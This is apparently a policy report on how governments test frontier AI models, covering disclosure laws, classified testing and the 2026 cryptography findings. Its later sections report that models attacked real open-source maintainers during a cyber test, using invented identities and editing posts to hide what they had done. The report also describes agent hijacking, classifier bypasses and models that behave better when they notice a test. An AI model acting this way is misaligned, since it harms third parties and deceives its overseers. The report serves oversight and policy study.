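**State laws.** Besides the quarterly summaries on internal models, California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws provide information that is hard to get from tests, but neither lets a state test a model or demand its weights. The states also depend on developers to recognize incidents and report them honestly.

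Published policies can still help outsiders detect when a company breaks its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the California law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own policy required. OpenAI disputed this. The accusation would have been much harder to make if the policy had been secret.

**The Federal Trade Commission.** The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted Anthropic executives to testify. This is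 the clearest recent case of an American agency using compulsory powers to get safety records from frontier developers.

FTC investigators can compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote internally, much as METR did. But the agency looks for violations of consumer law and doesn't measure what a model can do, and it usually keeps the documents confidential. A law against deception also constrains a company less if it makes few safety claims. The FTC's powers therefore work best alongside laws such as California's, which require companies to make specific statements that investigators can check.

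### Trade secrets, security and delay

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since a rival could save months by learning which training methods work.

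Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to keep information from the public than from a government. Drug companies tell the FDA how they make their products, and federal officials can go to prison for leaking trade secrets. Companies may also call information confidential because it is embarrassing. CSET expects them to hesitate to report harmful incidents for this reason, and suggests that a government body could receive sensitive reports and pass them to the agencies that need them.

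When officials keep evidence secret, the public can't tell whether they have judged it well. METR's right to disclose important redactions is an easy way to reduce this problem. California has a similar rule for the safety documents that developers publish. A company may remove trade secrets, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

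The security objection is strongest for weights, because every extra copy gives thieves another target and governments are not always safer than companies. Hackers stole records on about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office in an attack discovered in 2015. Testers can avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's computers, as METR does, though the developer may then see their secret test questions.

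Delay can be expensive when rivals release new models every few months. Newsday reported that some in the industry had expected the June order to allow the government more than 30 days, and suggested that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome. Testers can save time by starting on an earlier version of the model and using the last days to check what has changed. This shortens the final test but doesn't replace it, because some early results will be out of date by then.

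### A bargaining case: one week before release

Suppose a developer offers a government testing body one week with a new model before its release. The testers would get a limited number of runs on the customer version, with its safeguards on, and would not see its reasoning records. The developer also wants to approve anything the testers publish. The testing body has no legal power to demand more.

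Five people can do 25 person-days in that week. The sample budget for repeating a developer's tests allowed five people three months, or about 325 person-days, 13 times as much. In a week, the team could run its existing automated tests and look for ways around the safeguards, but it could not conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

The developer can threaten to release the model without a government test or to stop cooperating on later tests. It can also offer better access next time. But it wants things from the government too. A government test can reassure customers and reveal flaws before criminals find them, and the testers have some secret knowledge of weapons that the developer can't get elsewhere.

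The government can offer developers a quick answer, secure handling of their information and early notice of any flaws. It can also threaten to decline to test a model and say why. This threat is more credible if the testing body publishes the same facts for every model, including how long it had for the test and which kinds of access it got. A developer that gave little time or access would then look worse than its rivals without the government singling it out. CAISI gave up much of this threat when it stopped publishing its reports on models. Trump also weakened its position on the day of the pact by promising never to "stifle" AI.

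The testers' requests matter as much as their threats. They should ask for earlier and deeper access before they ask for a later release, because access is likely to cost the developer far less. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $10 million. Delaying the release by three more weeks would cost $210 million, and the testers probably can't offer anything worth that much. Preparing an earlier version of the model without safeguards and sharing its reasoning records might take ten engineers two weeks. At $500,000 per engineer a year, that would cost about $200,000, or a thousandth as much.

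A government with legal powers can put more pressure on a developer. If the developer had $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million. The developer would then accept a three-week delay rather than refuse access if it thought the chance of that fine was above 35%. The real chance is probably much lower, because regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offense. The developer could also threaten to keep the model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. But a company that withholds a model loses European customers to its rivals.

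A reasonable deal would give the testers access to an earlier version of the model three weeks before the release. They would test it on the developer's own servers, without safeguards and with full reasoning records, then spend the final week checking the finished model. The developer could remove trade secrets from the published report, but it could not change the conclusions or stop the testers from saying publicly that important evidence was missing.

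If the developer refuses all of this, the testing body should probably still accept the week of testing, because even a short test may find a serious flaw in time to fix it. It should refuse only if the developer insists on a veto over the findings. When it publishes, it should describe the access it had and state that this was too little to judge the model's dangerous abilities. If it reported only that it had found no problems, the developer could present a week of limited testing as government approval.

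## How to run classified research and keep it open to outside checks

A government can't publish everything its testers learn. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires accurate facts about nuclear weapons, and a test of attacks on military networks describes the flaws in those networks. Governments therefore classify some of this research, which legally restricts its data, methods or results to people with a security clearance. Classified research can give governments knowledge that no developer has, but outsiders can't easily judge its quality.

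### What a government can study that a company can't

Zelikow and colleagues divided a government's work on AI threats into testing commercial products, including how people might misuse them, and working out what tools an enemy might design. Both need similar skills and often the same models. But testers start with a model a company built for its customers, while researchers studying hostile tools start with an enemy's aims and ask what kind of model would serve them.

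A hostile state could train a model on data that no American company has, such as military records, criminal files or readings from its own sensors. Zelikow and colleagues thought governments might need to learn what such a model could do by building models "designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". This would help a government prepare defenses and show intelligence agencies the signs that another country was doing the same.

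Intelligence about enemies also improves ordinary product tests. Suppose a spy agency knows that a hostile group has a laboratory but is stuck on one step in making a nerve agent. Testers can check whether a model helps with that step, while a company without this knowledge has to test every step or guess. Classified weapons data lets testers tell a correct answer from one that only sounds right. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone works them out, so a developer could break the law just by writing its own answer key.

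The results are hard to share because a nuclear scientist who tells a company's engineer which of a model's ten answers was right has revealed a secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic found a partial solution. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the agency was free to share, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic said the classifier had been right 96% of the time in early tests.

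Secret research on tools an attacker might use can look like weapons development, and sometimes only the intention differs. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked. The agency considered this defensive, but some officials had worried that it broke an international treaty. A government that trains dangerous models in secret will face the same suspicion, so it needs someone outside the program who can confirm what the models are for.

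### People, computers and money

In October 2024 a memorandum from President Biden divided American AI testing among several agencies. The US AI Safety Institute led voluntary tests with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, handled classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Department of Energy handled those of nuclear dangers. Britain had already connected its institute to its security services, and Zelikow and colleagues thought it might be further along in such testing. Both countries kept a civilian body in the lead, and Zelikow and colleagues expected this to help keep political support among allies.

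The staff need security clearances. In 2025 the American government took about eight months to grant one at the top-secret level. A researcher on a two-year term who started while waiting could do only unclassified work for the first third of the term. An agency can avoid the wait by hiring people who already have clearances, but few of them have worked on frontier models. Clearances also normally require American citizenship.

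Cleared staff work in rooms protected against eavesdropping, on computers with no internet connection. To test a closed model there, they need the developer to deliver its weights or install the model in a data center reserved for secret work, and to do so again for each new version. The developer then can't see the test questions, but it has to trust the government with its most valuable property. The national laboratories suit this work because they have kept both secrets and supercomputers secure for decades. Zelikow and colleagues mentioned plans for secure AI computing at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Livermore in California.

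The largest public figure for secret AI spending is the $9 billion for US spy agencies that news outlets reported in May 2026. It is 900 times CAISI's yearly allocation and more than twice all federal agencies' combined estimate for AI research in fiscal 2025. Tests of commercial models probably get a small share, because spy agencies want AI mainly to sort through intercepted messages and satellite pictures, and the chips for that are expensive.

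Secrecy also costs money. The office that oversees classification estimated that federal agencies spent about $18 billion protecting secrets in fiscal 2017. A testing body's share is modest. The sample budget for devising new tests includes $12 million a year for secure facilities, about a ninth of that budget. Delay is probably a bigger problem than cost, since a developer may release its next model before a new tester gets a clearance.

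### How American testing became more secret in 2026

In early May 2026 the government was expanding its civilian testing. CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI also published some of its findings.

President Trump changed the arrangement on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which the government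 helps them choose. The partners get early access partly so that they can secure critical infrastructure. Under the order's terms, these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

The new process covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST.

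A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, identifies National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the halt as a pause, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

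The White House reviewed its finished testing framework with companies on August 4. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order made only the benchmark and the threshold secret, not the framework. An official replied that leaving the details unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only participating companies can see the details.

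Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies under review, had seen a draft earlier and sent joint comments, so they had a say in rules that their smaller competitors couldn't read. They reportedly wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

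Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, according to ABC News. In November, the White House didn't answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the center.

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, list of participants and legal basis, and on September 1 it sued four agencies that had not provided them (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It told the court that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because developers were already putting new models through the review. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus found nearly everything of interest blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Around the end of October the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it had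 made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The text may eventually be released under freedom-of-information law, but probably too late to affect the models now under review.

In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters also reported that six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross already had a role there when he helped stop its reports in June. In November ABC News, citing two former officials, described the new reporting line as informal. The June order is a public document, but most of what the public knows about the halt and the reporting line comes from unnamed people.

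### Reasons for the changes

Security is the best reason for keeping parts of the process secret. Campus Technology notes that a detailed benchmark for cyberattacks could help criminals evaluate and improve their own systems. Secrecy also stops developers from training a model on the test questions, or adjusting it to score just below the threshold. If a public report showed that a model on sale was unusually good at one kind of attack, criminals would know which model to buy.

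These arguments apply to test questions, attack methods and some recent results, but not to the rules for taking part, the list of companies or the government's legal authority. Publishing how many days a developer gives the NSA, for example, wouldn't help a criminal.

The White House brought CAISSI closer to improve coordination. An official told The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown the need for it. This is plausible, because several agencies may want to test the same model within 30 days, and someone has to decide who tests what. But some of the confusion came from the June order, which gave similar work to a second group. A written agreement between the agencies could also divide the work without changing whom the testers report to.

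Some people quoted by ABC News thought that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI can't block a release, so a White House official willing to call a chief executive may be the most effective help it can get. The argument about money is weaker because Congress decides the center's funding, and a committee that can't see the center's work has less reason to increase it.

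### What outsiders lost

Published benchmarks improve because outsiders find mistakes in them. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to check 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, Princeton's bug-fixing benchmark. It discarded 68% of them, many because the task description was too vague or the unit tests rejected correct answers. A secret benchmark could have similar flaws for years, and the NSA would base its decisions on wrong scores.

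Secrecy also makes the threshold harder to challenge. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's public criteria. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can work out whether its model passes that threshold, and anyone can argue that the number is too high or too low. The EU's measure is crude because it doesn't account for what a model can do. A threshold based on abilities is better in principle, but only if someone outside the agency can check how it works.

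White House direction adds a risk of political influence. Kratsios and Cairncross work for a president who promotes the AI industry, and critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute findings to please companies. They could also exaggerate findings about a company the administration dislikes, as it disliked Anthropic earlier in the year. As long as the reports stay secret, outsiders have almost no way to find out whether anyone has changed a result. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, called this kind of secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result.

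Foreign researchers have lost access too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that American allies outside the process don't know how the framework works. Zelikow and colleagues warned in 2024 that habits of national security work, and laws such as American arms export controls, were "bound to obstruct" work with allies. Secrecy also affects the developers, because many of their engineers are foreign citizens who may not be able to read the government's findings about their own model.

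The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret for a time, but it has given no good public reason for hiding the framework. Moving CAISSI toward the White House would be easier to defend if the center still published its reports, since readers could compare those from before and after the change.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. Nobody had settled in advance who should be told of such a discovery or who could decide what to do about it.

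The first findings were made public in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check and needed human experts.

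The later findings concerned cryptography that people rely on today. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that these conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

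The public heard about it on December 2, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. A bank's head of security who read both would not have known how urgently to act. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

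On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

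In a joint public statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They announced no pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This reads like a polite refusal, though the companies may have stopped some of the work without announcing it.

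The NSA then disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause, as *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same day. The NSA probably did make the request, because two news organizations reported it and the agency did not clearly deny it.

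The NSA had to ask because it had little power to order. An American agency can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it usually can't classify a company's own mathematics. Nuclear weapon designs are the main exception. The June order didn't create a power to stop research either. The companies therefore decided whether to continue, and they decided with the government what to tell the public. No one has reported that independent cryptographers or Congress took part in either decision.

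VandeHei suggests that the NSA has more influence than its legal powers imply. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens this to a "secret regulatory regime". He names no models, so the claim is hard to check, but it is consistent with the White House's brief ban in June on foreigners using two of Anthropic's models. If he is right, an officially voluntary process sometimes works like a license, and a developer whose model is rejected has no published rule to appeal to.

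#### Was a pause a good idea?

The history of public-key cryptography gives some support to Goldwasser's argument. Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ invented the technique between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept it secret until 1997, but American researchers had published the same ideas by 1978. Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of a few years at most, and AI will probably shorten such leads.

Even a short lead can be valuable, though. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to new encryption by the first half of 2027, and most other organizations will be slower. Withholding attack methods during that time is sensible. Stopping the research is harder to justify, because defenders need to know which systems are weak and how long they have. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts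 think controls on research would damage national security. The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding controls, but the independent experts have less of one.

US intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. That risk is a stronger argument for improving security at the companies, or for moving the work to a protected government site, than for abandoning the work.

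The NSA is also an interested party because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. In 2006 NIST approved a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever designed it could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden increased the suspicion that such a key existed. An outside panel then advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice itself. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skills to attack top models and handle an encryption crisis. That may be true of cryptography, but then nobody else in the government can tell when the NSA is wrong, which is a reason to build a second group of experts.

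### Safeguards that keep the secrets

A government can keep a test secret and still publish its rules. The division below would withhold what criminals and hostile states could use and release most of what an outside critic needs.

| Information | When to publish |
|---|---|
| Terms of the testing framework, participating companies, legal basis | At once |
| Which models the government tested, for how long and with what access | When the developer releases the model |
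| Summary of results for each type of danger | Within 90 days of the release |
| Software and cryptographic flaws | After a fix is widely available |
| Test questions and attack methods | When testers stop using them, if still harmless |
| Nuclear weapons data and intelligence sources | Not in any foreseeable time |

**Public summaries** have to contain enough detail for readers to judge their claims. In June 2026 allied intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They urged boards and executives to make sure their defenses would hold up in a real incident. Readers have to take the evidence for a warning like this on trust. A useful summary would also give the kind of ability tested, the number of attempts, whether the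 safeguards were on, and how confident the testers were, none of which would show an attacker how to carry out an attack.

**Delayed release** needs a date that applies unless someone acts to change it. Most American secrets become public automatically after 25 years, when few people will care what a 2026 model could do. Google's security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI testing body could use the same period for its summaries and allow an extension only if a senior official signs a written reason. American rules already forbid officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, and a signed reason would make that rule easier to enforce.

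**Cleared outside reviewers** can check the parts that stay secret. The JASON group, made up mostly of university scientists with clearances, has advised the American government on defense problems since 1960. Ten reviewers working 30 days a year at $2,000 a day would cost $600,000, or 6% of CAISSI's allocation. They could look for flaws in the benchmark, repeat a few tests and publish an unclassified opinion. If the reviewers had included two or three independent cryptographers, they could have pointed out that the December 2 notices seemed to contradict each other.

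Reviewers of this kind can be effective. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had access to secret files, examined the NSA's mass collection of American phone records. It reported publicly that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the program in that form the following year.

But an administration can get rid of its reviewers. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it unable to act as a full board. JASON nearly closed in 2019 when the Pentagon ended its contract. Reviewers of AI tests should therefore have fixed terms, funding from Congress, and a legal right to report their findings directly to Congress.

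**Reports to the legislature** reach people who can change the law or the budget, but in the United States different committees oversee different agencies. The House Science Committee oversees NIST and wrote the bill on CAISSI, while the NSA answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees. Members who understand the testing center may therefore never see the NSA's results. Congress could require one classified report on frontier models for all of these committees, with a public version. The Government Accountability Office, which has auditors with security clearances, could check the report.

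The public version should contain numbers that are hard to explain away, such as how many models the government tested, how often it asked a developer to delay or change one, and how often an official outside the testing body altered a finding. To make that last count possible, testers would need to keep their original conclusions on file, with the name of anyone who changed them. There is a precedent for publishing such numbers. The US government keeps some software flaws secret so that its spies can use them, but it must by law report how many it discloses. It disclosed 39 in 2023.

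The same system for software flaws offers a model for discoveries like those of December. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, a board with members from the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the NSA and other agencies decides whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw. The NSA runs the board's office but doesn't decide alone. A similar board for AI discoveries could have a few weeks to decide, take advice from cleared outside experts and be required to inform the relevant committees of Congress at the start. It should also have to put any request to pause research in writing, with a reason and an end date. A company could still refuse, but Congress would know what the government had asked for and why.

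## What government testers have found and missed

A testing body's money, staff and access are worth only what its testers find out with them. Three questions help to judge a particular case:

1. Did the public body find something the developer had not reported?
2. Did the developer change anything as a result?
3. Did the public learn of it?

The table applies them to the main cases. The last column places each case on the five levels of capacity, which run from receiving reports to building frontier models.

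| Case | New finding? | Change by the developer? | Public? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within a day | Yes, two months later | Devising new tests |
| Weak safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Yes | In outline | Devising new tests |
| Attacks by two OpenAI models on a secure network, 2026 | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Devising new tests |
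| Misconduct by Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes, within a week | Devising new tests |
| Persuasion by AI, June 2026 | Yes | None known | Yes | Devising new tests |
| Weaknesses of DeepSeek's models, 2025 | Yes | None known | Yes | Mostly repeating tests |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | No | No finding to act on | Yes, months later | Receiving reports, late |

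### Flaws that developers fixed

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf. The testers found two previously unknown security flaws. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and pose as the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

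UK AISI concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work at Anthropic. Government testers found that a conversation could get past a classifier completely if a false note said a human had already reviewed it. They also found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards, because similar tricks would still have worked if it had blocked only that one.

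These are the best results any government can show, since the testers found something new and the products became safer. But the public heard about them from the companies, which chose what to describe. OpenAI said some of UK AISI's reports led to fixes but did not explain what happened to the rest. The flaws were almost certainly real, because a company has no reason to invent faults in its own product.

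### The hardest British cyber test

UK AISI's best-known result of 2026 is about how well models can break into computer networks without human help. It tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The first range to become widely known, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. A month later, a newer version solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

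Unlike both of these ranges, the next one, Zero Energy, had no weaknesses planted for a model to find. UK AISI built it with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to simulate the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title got into the network on every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

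Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault ended its twelfth run early. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this test range is very likely above 78%.

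The rate on a real company's network could be much lower. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be just after breaking in, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. UK AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

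Part of the finding was already known. In August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber rating in its safety policy. The company gave GPT-6 Astra that rating when it released the model, about three months before UK AISI published. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. UK AISI tested almost exactly this, so its result provided an outside check on OpenAI's rating of its own model.

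Zero Energy's result also went further than that of a private test. The security firm Irregular had examined the same model in September, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both results may be right, since Zero Energy gave the model a head start and Irregular's hardest targets may have been tougher. Irregular also measured how well the model could avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy did not measure this ability, which could matter a great deal on a network with alert defenders.

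It is hard to tell whether OpenAI changed anything because of the test. The company told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests after UK AISI had examined a pre-release version. But OpenAI's own rating already called for extra safeguards. The effect on the rest of the government is clearer. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organizations that their risks had changed. The agency could give that advice with more authority because another public body had run the test.

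Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister responsible for AI, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. If a team of ten built it at $250,000 a person per year, it cost about $1 million, or about 500 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs. UK AISI can still use the range to compare models by cost and speed, but it needs a harder one to find out what the Astra models can't do.

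### Comparing models from different developers

A developer can test its own models more thoroughly than any government, but it rarely has the same access to its rivals' models. A public body can give every developer's models the same test. UK AISI used its cyber tests to compare open-weight models with closed ones and found the open models were four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap had previously been six to ten months.

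No single developer can fix this or could be expected to report it, but the finding is useful to defenders. If it still holds, criminals may have a free model as good at hacking as the Astra models by mid-2027.

### The test that attacked a real project

In July 2026 UK AISI discovered serious misconduct by a frontier model, partly because its own test had allowed it. UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them 122 times. The models had internet access so they could download tools, and the agency had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

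UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

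Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The misconduct began on July 25. UK AISI noticed on July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No one was watching the test itself as it ran. Staff stopped everything within an hour of being alerted.

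The software developer and blogger Simon Willison thought the setup explained the attacks, which he called "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters. UK AISI accepted part of this criticism. It had not told the agents to keep away from real people, and a mistake in some of the prompts made agents believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But in other runs the agents had everything they needed and still misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the task prompt also listed the networks that were in scope.

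A follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), gives more reason to blame the model as well as the setup. UK AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

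UK AISI then looked for the same behavior in GPT-6 Astra, this time with simulated software projects as the potential targets. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model attacked them in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the testers prohibited internet use, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI had praised the model for respecting the limits of its tasks. It may well do so better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI's results suggest that it does so reliably only when the limits are explicit. The second test was better than the first because it produced a more precise result and put no real person at risk.

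Anthropic probably changed something partly in response to UK AISI's findings. On July 30, five days before UK AISI published, the company had disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to those incidents and to UK AISI's together. UK AISI added the evidence of deception, behavior that Anthropic later called "a severe form of dishonesty".

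UK AISI now requires a reason for giving a model internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. By early August it had searched about 40,000 records of past tests for misconduct it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The search was necessary because UK AISI had been giving models open internet access for some time, and one might have abused it before July.

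Both of UK AISI's most prominent cyber results of 2026 involved a configuration mistake. The mistakes didn't overturn the main findings, but they made them harder to interpret. A second team could catch such errors with a few days of checking before the first run.

### Persuasion and sabotage

Government testers can also study dangers that developers no longer prioritize. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks under its main safety policy. Fourteen months later, UK AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity (Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026). The donations were real, which makes the fundraising result stronger than one based on what people say they believe after a conversation.

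An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain the effect. They had 19 models discuss politics with almost 77,000 British adults. The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Training a model only to persuade would therefore probably make it less accurate.

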